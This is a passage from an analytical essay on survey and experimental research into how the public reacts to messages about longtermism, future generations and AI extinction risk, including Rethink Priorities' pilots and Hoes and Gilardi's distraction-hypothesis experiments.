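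The averages alone do not show how large these differences are. A reader pointed out to Rethink Priorities that a gap between 5.1 and 5.9 would be huge if nearly everyone answered 5 or 6, but not that big if answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7. The last column of the table therefore gives the probability of superiority, the chance that a rating of one item is higher than a rating of another, with a tie usually counted as half. At 50%, neither item has an advantage, and at 100%, one is always rated higher.

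Suppose that 66 people in every hundred rated AI safety higher than longtermism, 24 rated the two equally and 10 rated longtermism higher. In this invented example, the probability of superiority would be 66% plus half of 24%, or 78%, so a figure of 78% need not mean that 78 people in a hundred rated AI safety higher. It is safer to treat it as a forecast of the share of people who would choose AI safety if they had to pick one. Rethink Priorities interpreted a similar figure this way, estimating that about 70% of people would choose effective giving over longtermism.

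The figure also gives a rough idea of how much people disagreed. Subtract each person's rating of longtermism from their rating of AI safety. The average gap is 6.00 − 4.75 = 1.25 points. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the share of people with a positive gap is

Φ(1.25/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since Φ(0.77) is about 0.78, s must be about 1.25/0.77, or 1.6 points. Someone one standard deviation below the average would therefore rate longtermism about 0.4 points *above* AI safety. This is only an approximation, because real ratings are whole numbers, but it suggests that a substantial minority preferred longtermism.

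Probability of superiority doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one item to another. If everyone rated AI safety 6 and longtermism 5, the figure would be 100%, even though the average gap would be smaller than in the British pilot. Reports of message tests should therefore give the averages as well.

The average British response to longtermism was mildly favourable in absolute terms, at 4.75 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. But people often agree with anything that sounds well-meaning. In a discussion of an earlier survey, *The long term future*, one commenter warned that people will often agree both with a statement about future people and with its opposite. A score slightly above the midpoint may reflect this habit rather than real support.

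A deliberately mediocre item would help show what a low score means. One reader suggested "Effective Lawnmowing", and David Moss, who manages the survey team at Rethink Priorities, agreed that a benchmark at the negative end would be useful. If lawnmowing scored 4.75, as longtermism did, few people would take longtermism's score as a sign of support.

### Why longtermism may have come last

Moss listed several possible explanations besides the obvious one, that people care less about distant generations than about dangers to themselves. The name "longtermism" may be unclear, or people may distrust an "ism" because it sounds like an ideology. The description of longtermism was abstract and emphasised distance by mentioning effects hundreds or thousands of years away, while the one for catastrophic risk named pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Reducing those risks also benefits people alive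 today, so respondents could like it for selfish reasons.

Abstraction is unlikely to fully explain longtermism's poor result. The American test of names and descriptions also included "global priorities research", which Rethink Priorities described as a field that identifies humanity's most pressing issues and works out how to address them. That description names no threat either, yet only longtermism stood out for doing badly.

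Another difference, which may matter more, is that longtermism is the only one of the seven British items presented as a view about moral priorities. The other six describe people doing something useful, such as reducing threats or choosing charities carefully. Someone can like efforts to prevent nuclear war without deciding how important they are compared with schools or hospitals, but to like longtermism they have to accept that the far future ranks near the top of their moral priorities.

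A tester could separate these explanations by writing both ideas in the same form. One version might read "Protecting people alive today from threats such as pandemics and nuclear war", and the other "Protecting people who will live hundreds of years from now from threats such as pandemics and nuclear war". If the gap nearly disappeared, the form of the original description would be the likely cause. If it stayed close to 1.25 points, distance in time would be a much better explanation.

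The British design may also have exaggerated the gap, because everyone rated all seven items. A respondent who has just rated pandemic preparedness might give longtermism a lower rating for neglecting urgent problems, an objection that might not occur to someone who saw only longtermism.

A tester can easily check for this by randomising the order of the seven items and comparing only the first rating from each respondent. With 1,200 respondents, about 170 would see each item first. The comparison is between subjects, provided that respondents do not see the whole list before they begin. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and no weighting, it could reliably detect a gap of about 0.45 points. That is too imprecise to separate AI safety from effective giving, but more than precise enough to detect a gap of 1.25.

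Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that longtermist arguments fail, because respondents read only a definition, with no reasons to accept it. Rethink Priorities cautioned that some longtermist messages might still do better than messages about catastrophic risk, and its earlier tests had found large differences between messages. The 2022 and 2024 results are compatible because people can like a sentence about their grandchildren's descendants and still dislike a philosophical view about the next thousand years.

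The results support only part of Alexander's advice on how to introduce AI risk. They support not beginning with longtermism, but they don't test his proposal to begin with the chance that AI will kill the listener and everyone they know, because the British description of AI safety did not mention death or extinction. It used the same moderate wording that American respondents had seen. That description, with its promise to make AI safe through research and regulation, beat longtermism, but neither Alexander nor MacAskill had proposed this approach.

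Liking a topic also differs from other outcomes, such as wanting to learn more about it. When Rethink Priorities asked people in the British pilot which topic they would most like to learn more about, catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Pandemic preparedness did relatively badly despite being one of the best-liked items, perhaps because people felt they had heard enough about it during Covid-19.

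The question about learning let respondents choose only one topic, according to the bettors' question *Would a larger share of the UK public be interested in learning ...*. Catastrophic risk reduction includes pandemics and dangerous technology, so people interested in all these risks had to pick one, which split the responses among similar topics. A topic with a low share could have been many people's second choice. Asking people to rate their interest in each topic would avoid this problem.

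In both countries, younger people liked longtermism more than older people did, though it still did poorly among the young. The American trend depends partly on small numbers of respondents in the youngest and oldest groups. Even so, a group that recruits at universities should be wary of applying the national average to its own audience.

### What bettors expected

Rethink Priorities opened six betting questions on Manifold, and the bets show which of these results were surprising. Bettors were right about both questions on how Americans would react to the names. They gave a 70% chance that Americans would prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", and a 67% chance that Americans would prefer "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security".

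All four of their mistakes were about the British pilot:

| Question | Bettors' favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective giving or AI safety? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
| Effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Effective giving or pandemic preparedness? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
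| Which would more people want to learn about, AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |

In three of the four cases, bettors underestimated how much the public would like work on large risks compared with better charity. Their most confident prediction, in *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?*, was wrong.

A Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts by averaging the squared difference between the probability given to the favoured answer and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. The bettors scored 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

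This is still weak evidence that the bettors were bad forecasters. If their probabilities had been accurate and the questions independent, they would have made at least four mistakes about 9% of the time. But the questions were related. Effective giving appeared in two of them, for example, so one misjudgement about its appeal could have caused two errors. Rethink Priorities suggested that opening more questions to betting before anyone knows the results would be a stronger test.

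### Follow-up since 2024

Rethink Priorities also asked people to explain their reactions in their own words. The answers might show whether people objected to the name, the focus on the distant future or something else. In March 2025 it reported on Manifund that a post about these answers was in draft. In its later updates there, it mentioned neither the finished post nor a replication of the longtermism result.

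It did publish two further studies of wording that October, in *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025). They tested phrases that the Centre for Effective Altruism was considering for its website, and longtermism was not among them. In the first study, 1,453 American adults rated a range of taglines. Those containing "do good better" or "doing good better" consistently attracted less support and less interest in learning about effective altruism. But the taglines also differed in other ways, and the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the data.

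They therefore ran another study with 1,006 people and two matched pairs of phrases. One pair was "An evidence based way to do the most good" and "An evidence based way to do good better". The other pair used the same contrast after "A framework for". In both pairs, the "most good" version scored clearly higher on support and interest. Moss found no sign that the effect depended on age, sex or being a student.

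The longtermism result has not been tested in the same way. It is larger than most differences between messages and appeared in two countries, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But participants in both countries read essentially the same description, so the British pilot repeated any flaw in the American wording. Testing several matched descriptions of longtermism would be more informative than showing the original to another large sample.

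Rethink Priorities planned to test more framings, and to use realistic adverts to measure whether people sign up to a mailing list. Its next step after the tagline studies was to compare AI framings with general effective altruist ones. Before the project began, Marcus Abramovitch, one of its funders, wrote on Manifund that he worried people would place too much confidence in the results. For now, the pilots are good evidence against introducing AI risk with the word "longtermism" or that particular definition, but they don't show how a well-written appeal to future generations would do.

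## Testing arguments about future generations

People who dislike the word "longtermism", or a one-sentence definition of it, might still accept the underlying argument that human extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors to rebuild. Psychologists have measured how many people agree, and have tested whether the case for future generations changes what people believe, which policies they support and how much they donate.

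### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans about extinction in general. Most (78%) called it bad, and participants' average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 on a seven-point scale. But these answers could reflect concern for everyone now alive, for the generations that would never exist, or for both.

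To separate the two reasons, the researchers adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Most people ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as the worst. The researchers then asked which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who counts only deaths will choose the first, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who thinks the lost future matters much more than the deaths will choose the second, which the researchers called judging extinction "uniquely bad".

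The table shows the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad among 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. Each person saw one randomly chosen version.

| Version | British | American | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
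| Humanity has a very long and happy future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues designed the zebra and sterility versions to draw attention away from human death and suffering. Both versions made more people judge extinction uniquely bad, though the American result for sterility could be due to chance. They concluded that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences.

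The reminder may have worked partly through a demand effect, because it told people in bold type what to consider. The version with a happy future added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which some people may value more than the lives of future people. The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, and the wording may have affected who did so. But the pattern holds if we count everyone. In Britain, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad was then 19% in the standard version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the happy future.

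The low figures for the standard version don't show that most people are indifferent to the future. Let the badness of everyone's death be 1, and let L be the added badness of losing the future. If badness is proportional to deaths, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying is 0.8, and the difference between 80% and 100% dying is 0.2 + L. The second difference is greater only if L is above 0.6. With eight billion people alive, someone could consider the lost future as bad as four billion deaths (L = 0.5) and still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad.

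The researchers also recruited people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the standard version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking judged extinction uniquely bad. This view may have drawn them to the cause, or they may have learned it from others after joining.

The study did not specify what caused the catastrophe, and none of its questions were about AI. Still, it supports part of Alexander's case for leaving out longtermism, because it found that people don't need an argument about future generations to want to prevent extinction. The results are also somewhat encouraging for MacAskill, since a few sentences about the future roughly doubled the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad.

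### Teaching people the longtermist argument

A fuller test is to give people the argument itself. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments that did this, with 1,033, 969 and 844 Americans. Some participants read four pages of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on why future people count, and others watched the first ten minutes of a lecture he gave. In the second experiment, the readers also spent at least three minutes writing about the text.

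All participants then rated how much they agreed with longtermist statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other outcome differed between experiments. In the first, it was support for legal reform to protect people living between 100 and a million years from now. In the second, participants decided how much of a possible $10 prize they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work to protect humanity's future. In the third, they could do up to 15 tedious number-checking tasks to earn money for the fund.

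The table gives each effect in standard deviations (Cohen's d). An effect of 0.2 is small, meaning that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Experiment and material | Longtermist beliefs | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1: book | 0.21 | Legal reform: 0.06* |
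| 1: lecture | 0.43 | Legal reform: 0.30 |
| 2: book and reflection | 0.09* | Donation: 0.21 |
| 2: lecture | 0.21 | Donation: 0.19 |
| 3: lecture | 0.23 | Effort: about 0* |

MacAskill's lecture changed beliefs in every experiment, and the third experiment is the best evidence that its content was responsible. In the first two, the control group filled in a personality questionnaire, so the groups also differed in whether they had watched a lecture. In the third, the control group watched a philosophy lecture on another subject. Average agreement was 71 after MacAskill's lecture and 66 after the other one.

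One of the statements, "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time," is very close to the definition of longtermism that did badly in Rethink Priorities' pilots. The two sets of results are compatible. Even the control group's average across all the statements was 66, and longtermism's rating in the British pilot is equivalent to 62.5 on the same scale, although the pilot measured liking rather than agreement.

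The experiments therefore show that a good explanation can make people somewhat more longtermist on average. The researchers did not ask how people felt about the word, so the results do not show whether the explanation wins over those who dislike it. The lecture may have persuaded sceptics or strengthened the views of people who already agreed. A tester could find out by asking for reactions to the word a week before the lecture, then comparing the lecture's effect on people who liked the word and people who disliked it.

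None of the outcomes concerned the risk from AI. The question about legal reform mentioned sentient AI, but only as something the law might protect, and the researchers included it as filler.

### Five appeals and support for climate policy

Believing that future people matter is of limited use to a campaign unless it changes views on a particular issue. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, tested this for climate change with 3,175 participants. They assigned people at random to write about their daily routine, as a control, or to one of five appeals:

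- **Letter:** write to someone born today, who will be 28 in 2050, about what you can do now to create a sustainable future for them.
- **Legacy:** write about what you want to leave behind and pass on to others.
- **Sacrifice:** write about the sacrifices of past generations and how you benefited.
- **Video:** watch a one-minute film about preserving the Grand Canyon for future generations.
- **Longtermism:** read 385 words from *What We Owe the Future*.

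The table again gives effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking results that were not significant.

| Appeal | Responsibility to future generations | Intentions to act | Policy support | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Legacy | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11* | 0.09* |
| Sacrifice | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.02* | 0.05* |
| Video | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10* | 0.08* |
| Longtermism | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05* |

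All five appeals made people feel more responsible for future generations and more inclined to act, but only the letter and the longtermist text clearly raised support for environmental policies. In their discussion, Syropoulos and colleagues also counted the legacy exercise as raising policy support, though its p-value was 0.073. Only the letter raised donations to a tree-planting charity. The control group gave an average of $3.31 from a possible $10 prize, and letter-writers gave 49 cents more.

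With five comparisons for each outcome, a Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold at 0.01. The letter's effect on policy support (p = 0.004) would remain significant, but its effect on donations (p = 0.012) and the longtermist text's effect on policy support (p = 0.019) would not. Those two results are still some evidence because the researchers specified the comparisons in advance, but they should be replicated before a campaign relies on them.

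The letter did best, but its result is also the hardest to interpret. Participants had to describe what they could do for sustainability, and a few minutes later they reported what they intended to do for the environment. They may have felt bound to stand by what they had just written. A tester could measure the effect of addressing a future recipient by having another group write the same letter to someone their own age.

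The longtermist text is more informative for anyone interested in AI because it did not mention climate change, so readers must have made the connection themselves. The effect on policy support was only 0.15 points on a six-point scale, but it suggests that a general argument about future people can change views on a specific issue. All the policy and donation outcomes concerned the environment, and Syropoulos and colleagues left it to future research whether the effects extend to threats such as advanced AI.

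### How far moral concern can stretch

Later experiments used a thought exercise adapted from MacAskill's book. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child approach, then said whether they would pick up the pieces and why. Next they read the question of whether it matters if the child will be cut in a week, a decade or a century, followed by the answer, "No. Harm is harm, whenever it occurs." They then read that future lives count as much as present ones, and wrote about what they could do for future generations.

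Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, tested this exercise on 8,775 people in three studies. Some of the American participants instead imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech. In the first study, the glass exercise raised moral concern for future people by 0.25 standard deviations and the committee exercise by 0.24. The control groups received no task, so some of the effect may come from having just read and written about the expected answer. The committee groups were also much smaller than the others, probably because more people quit before finishing. Those who stayed may already have cared more about the subject.

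The second study made participants trade off their concern for different groups. Each of 1,588 Americans divided 100 points among family and friends, strangers and people in need, nature, and future generations. Both exercises increased the share for future generations. Most of the increase came from family and friends, whose average fell from 65.9 points to 62.8 after the glass exercise. The average for strangers and people in need stayed at about 10.7. This is some evidence against the worry that concern for the future comes at the expense of people who suffer today, though allocating points in a survey requires no real sacrifice.

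In the third study, the researchers gave the glass exercise to people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and Britain. The exercise raised the allocation to future generations from about 10 points to 11. Law and colleagues did not measure donations, policy support or attitudes to AI risk.

Concern also declines for more distant generations. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked Americans how many future generations people should consider in collective decisions, counting 25 years as a generation. Most participants discounted the distant future to some degree, and their average answer was nine generations, though a few very large answers inflated that figure. Asked instead how much moral concern each generation deserved, these participants placed the first seven within their "outer circle" of concern and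 the eighth at its fringes. The glass exercise extended the range by a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

Seven generations is 175 years, long enough to include a reader's grandchildren and their grandchildren but not the "thousands of years" in Rethink Priorities' definition of longtermism. Law and colleagues suggested that about 80% of people may find policies to protect the future most appealing when campaigners stress benefits in the near future. They did not test this, and the outcomes they measured were about generations rather than AI.

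Greater concern does not always increase support for policy, either. In an experiment with 975 people recruited online, the glass exercise raised support for ten measures to protect future generations by 0.21 standard deviations. In a weighted national sample of about 1,000 American adults, it raised concern by 0.32 standard deviations but support by only 0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero.

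Many Americans already support such measures. In July 2024, at least 69.9% of a national sample favoured each of 20 proposals, such as funding research into how to give future generations a better life. Another national sample underestimated this support by 28 to 46 percentage points. The 20 proposals had been the most popular of 50 in an earlier survey, so not every policy for the future would have this much support. Telling people how many others agreed increased their own support, which gives campaigners an alternative to philosophical argument. None of the proposals concerned AI.

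### Letters from the future

If writing to a future person works, receiving a letter from one might work too, and would be easier to do on a large scale. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested this with 1,654 American parents. All read about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. A control group read a factual report. The others read AI-written letters in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, using the child's name and other details the parents had provided.

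Both kinds of letter clearly increased empathy with people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on donations to a reforestation charity. On the seven-point scale of policy support, the estimated effect was −0.01 for the stranger's letter (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18) and −0.05 for the more personal letter, the child's (−0.25 to 0.14).

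This null result is informative because the study was large enough to detect fairly small effects. The width of the intervals implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.65 points. Letter-writing in the climate experiment had an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, which would be about 0.3 points here. Both intervals exclude an effect of that size.

The two studies are compatible, however, because writing a letter takes more thought than reading one and the comparison groups differed. Powdthavee and colleagues compared letters with a report about the same two futures, so they tested whether a personal voice adds anything to the facts, not whether people respond to information about the future at all.

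The analysis also included only parents who had opened both scenarios, about two-thirds of those who passed the quality checks. That left 659 in the control group and 480 in the group with letters from their own child. The letters may have put more parents off, so the remaining groups may no longer be fully comparable.

The stranger's letter raised parents' empathy by 0.63 points but did not raise their policy support. Parents with one more point of empathy scored about 0.52 points higher on support, so if empathy caused support, the letter should have raised it by about 0.33 points (0.63 × 0.52). Perhaps empathy does not cause support, and caring people simply tend to have more of both. The letters also made parents think the good future was less likely, which may have cancelled the benefit of greater empathy.

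The longtermist lecture did not make people do more number-checking tasks, and both groups took on about 3.4. Syropoulos and colleagues still reported a significant *indirect* effect on effort. The lecture raised longtermist beliefs by 5.3 points, and each extra point went with 0.04 more tasks, which implies about 0.2 extra tasks. But the link between belief and effort is only a correlation. A campaign that wants people to act should measure action instead of inferring it from a change in belief.

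### Whether the results carry over to AI

The longtermist text could raise support for climate policy without mentioning climate because many readers already thought that pollution would harm later generations and that governments could reduce it. The same text would raise support for AI policy only if readers believed that AI endangers future people and that acting now would help. Many may not, so a message about AI would have to argue for both claims. A test of that message would measure the combined effect of those arguments and the appeal to future generations.

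Doubt about whether action will help appears to matter a great deal. Law et al. (2024) asked Americans to choose between saving people now and saving people in the future, with different chances of success. In one study, the choice was between a 50% chance of saving one person now and some chance of saving one person a century from now. On average, participants switched to the future option when the chance of saving the future person reached about 58%. In another study, the future option saved ten people, and participants switched at 52%. If they had given the extra nine lives full weight, they would have switched at about 6%.

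This may be partly because participants compared the percentages and paid little attention to the number of lives. The averages also exclude more than half of the participants, who lacked a clear switching point in at least one series of choices. Even so, the result is awkward for longtermists, whose argument relies on the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Readers who hardly distinguish one future life from ten may not be moved by trillions. Law et al. did not ask about AI, but they concluded that making people more certain that an action will work should increase their concern for future generations. Messages about AI might therefore work better if they explain why safety tests would help rather than how many descendants are at stake.

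Appeals to future generations may also add less to warnings about AI than to warnings about climate change. The worst effects of climate change will come after many of today's adults have died, so concern for later generations is much of the reason to act. Extinction from AI would kill the people being warned, and Schubert and colleagues found that people already feel strongly that extinction should be prevented. The appeal might add more to warnings about dangers that would leave most people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship.

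The climate results cannot confirm these predictions. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read either a future-generations case or an extinction case for AI risk and then compared their views on AI. Settling the factual part of the dispute between Alexander and MacAskill would require such an experiment, and it would have to be large. In the climate experiment, the longtermist text raised policy support by 0.14 standard deviations compared with an unrelated task. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 800 people per group. The difference in effect between two serious arguments about AI would probably be smaller than the difference between either argument and an unrelated task. If it were 0.07 standard deviations, the test would need about 3,200 people per group.

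## Randomised exposure to news about extinction or present harms

Critics who want the debate to focus on present harms say that talk of extinction diverts attention from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, called this the distraction hypothesis and tested it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly varied what participants read about AI and then asked them about AI, which none of the climate experiments did. They did not test a longtermist framing, so their results bear on the dispute between critics and campaigners rather than the one between Alexander and MacAskill.

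### Five headlines and three measures

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories would differ in content but not in tone or political slant. Each participant in the main treatment groups saw five of these headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

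The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part in more than one study.

| Study | Date (2024) | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 American | Capability (1–5) |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 American, 1,500 British | Likelihood and impact (1–10) |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 American | Capability (both scales), likelihood and impact (1–10) |

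The capability question asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a problem. Someone who thinks that AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no good way to answer. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might also mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they used all three measures to repeat the earlier tests and to find out whether people distinguish between them.

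In Studies 1 and 2, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. In Study 3, each person rated every statement in all three categories.

These questions measure beliefs about what AI can do, what it will do and how much that would matter. Hoes and Gilardi write about "concern", but none of the questions measures how worried people are. A person can be certain that AI will spread misinformation without being very troubled by it.

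### What the extinction headlines changed

The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they also reported p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | 1 | 0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
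| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | 3 | 0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | 1 | 0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–10) | 3 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | 2 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
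| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | 3 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The clearest result is that the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the evidence is weaker and the estimated effect is smaller relative to the length of the scale. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.61, so the relative effect could be as large as on the five-point scale.

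This result depends on the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi had found ambiguous. The main text gives no coefficients for the effect of extinction headlines on the perceived likelihood or impact of existential risks. The evidence that the headlines made people think AI was more powerful and dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made people expect extinction.

Most ratings of immediate risks rose after people read extinction headlines, contrary to what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from those risks. In Study 1, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher, about two-thirds of the increase for existential risks. The increase in immediate-harm ratings was smaller in Study 3 and was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. Perhaps frightening news about one danger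 makes people more suspicious of AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, because people who have just read about the end of humanity may find biased hiring software less serious. The unadjusted p-value was below 0.005, but the adjustment raised it to 0.051, just above the usual threshold.

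Adjusting the p-values sets a stricter threshold, so it is easier to conclude that there is no consistent effect. For a sceptical reader, the size of the fall and whether it recurred should therefore count for more than whether the adjusted p-value was below 0.05.

The effect did not recur in Study 3, which found a slight rise of 0.11 points. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, with a standard error of at most about 0.21, so chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict, because several results can be compared across the studies and this one differs the most.

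The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Nationality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. If the Americans in Study 2 had responded like those in Study 3, with a rise of 0.11, the British ratings would have had to fall by 0.95 points to produce the average change of −0.42. That fall would be more than twice the size of any other effect in the table. Hoes and Gilardi's data are public on Harvard Dataverse, so anyone can compare the two countries directly. Study 2 also used only one statement about immediate risks per person, which makes each answer noisier.

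### How large a distraction the results rule out

A p-value of 0.45 means that an estimate at least this far from zero would be common if extinction headlines had no effect on the perceived impact of immediate harms. It does not show that they had no effect. To see which effects remain plausible, we can calculate a confidence interval from the published figures.

A two-sided p-value of 0.45 corresponds to an estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore

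0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146 points,

and the approximate 95% interval is

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or −0.18 to 0.40.

Study 3 is therefore compatible with a small fall, no change, or a rise of up to 0.40 points, but not with the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 or one half that size. The same calculation gives a range of −0.18 to 0.32 for the likelihood of immediate risks and −0.11 to 0.39 for AI's capability to cause them on the ten-point scale. Study 3's results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on all three measures.

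That is evidence against a large distraction effect because the intervals are narrow. If Study 3 had used a quarter as many people and found the same difference of 0.11, the standard error would have doubled to 0.29, the p-value would have risen to about 0.71, and the interval would have run from −0.46 to 0.68. Despite the higher p-value, the evidence against a large distraction effect would have been weaker, because the interval would no longer have excluded the fall found in Study 2.

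A fall of 0.18 points would be equivalent to 18 in every 100 readers lowering their rating by one point out of ten after seeing five headlines once. Whether that is large enough to matter is a judgement call. A critic might argue that people see such headlines every week and that small effects add up, while a defender might reply that the best estimate is a rise. Study 3's results rule out a fall of 0.2 points, but not one of 0.1.

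Weighting Studies 2 and 3 equally gives an average effect on perceived impact of −0.155, with an interval from about −0.36 to 0.05. Study 3 deserves more weight because each person rated more statements, but there is no good reason to ignore Study 2. Together, the studies suggest that extinction headlines do not reduce the perceived likelihood of present harms by much, but their effect on how serious those harms seem is less certain.

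The total of 10,800 participants can also make the results look more precise than they are, because each estimate in the table comes from a comparison within a single study. If the four groups in Study 3 had about 1,200 people each, a standard error of 0.146 would imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. That is implausibly wide for a ten-point scale, where the maximum, with half the ratings at 1 and half at 10, is 4.5. With a more typical standard deviation of 2 to 2.5 points, the same standard error would imply roughly 380 to 590 people per group. Working backwards from the standard error in this way is a better guide to the precision of a message test than the number of participants in the abstract.

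### Whether people care more about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. In Study 3, participants rated existential risks as considerably less likely than immediate risks, and AI as less capable of causing them. But these ratings don't directly measure concern. AI is already producing biased decisions and misinformation, so people would be expected to rate such harms as more likely than extinction, which has not happened. Even a person who considers a 5% chance of extinction the most alarming fact about AI would still rate job losses as more likely.

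Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, as about equal to that of immediate risks and even benefits. Taken literally, this would mean that human extinction is about as significant as biased software. Yet Schubert and colleagues had found that Americans feel strongly that extinction should be prevented. Participants may have rated everything highly, leaving little room at the top of the scale. Or they may have marked existential risks down for being unlikely, although they were told to assume that the outcome had happened.

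The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presented the finding to the public as greater worry about present problems. The ratings support the narrower claim that people think present problems are more probable. A campaign would need to ask people directly to learn which danger worries them more.

In the same announcement, Hoes described the main result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites the result as good news for people trying to build public pressure for regulation. Campaigners can reasonably conclude that mentioning extinction will not make an audience dismiss job losses or deepfakes, but the result does not show that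 mentioning it helps.

Ratings also don't capture one kind of distraction, because people can give high scores to every danger. Someone might think that bias is likely and serious but spend their time campaigning about superintelligence instead. Questions that force a choice would detect this. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, to rate the importance of other social issues, and to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. In Study 2 they added support for AI governance and policies. These were among 19 outcomes they measured, but they report coefficients only for capability, likelihood and impact in the main text, with the rest in a supplementary appendix. The headline finding therefore concerns beliefs about AI, and is not evidence that extinction news raises or lowers support for regulation.

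### Competition for news space, money and laws

The control group saw no news, but in a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about bias. Suppose people rate the seriousness of AI bias at 7.0 after reading either nothing or extinction stories, and at 7.5 after reading stories about bias. Extinction stories would pass Hoes and Gilardi's test because they do not lower the rating. But an editor who ran them instead of stories about bias would leave readers half a point less concerned about bias.

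To measure that loss, a tester would compare the extinction group with the group that read about immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi's design allows this comparison, but the coefficients above do not provide it. The comparison would show only how large the loss would be if extinction stories pushed out other stories. Whether they do depends on editors, whom the experiment did not study.

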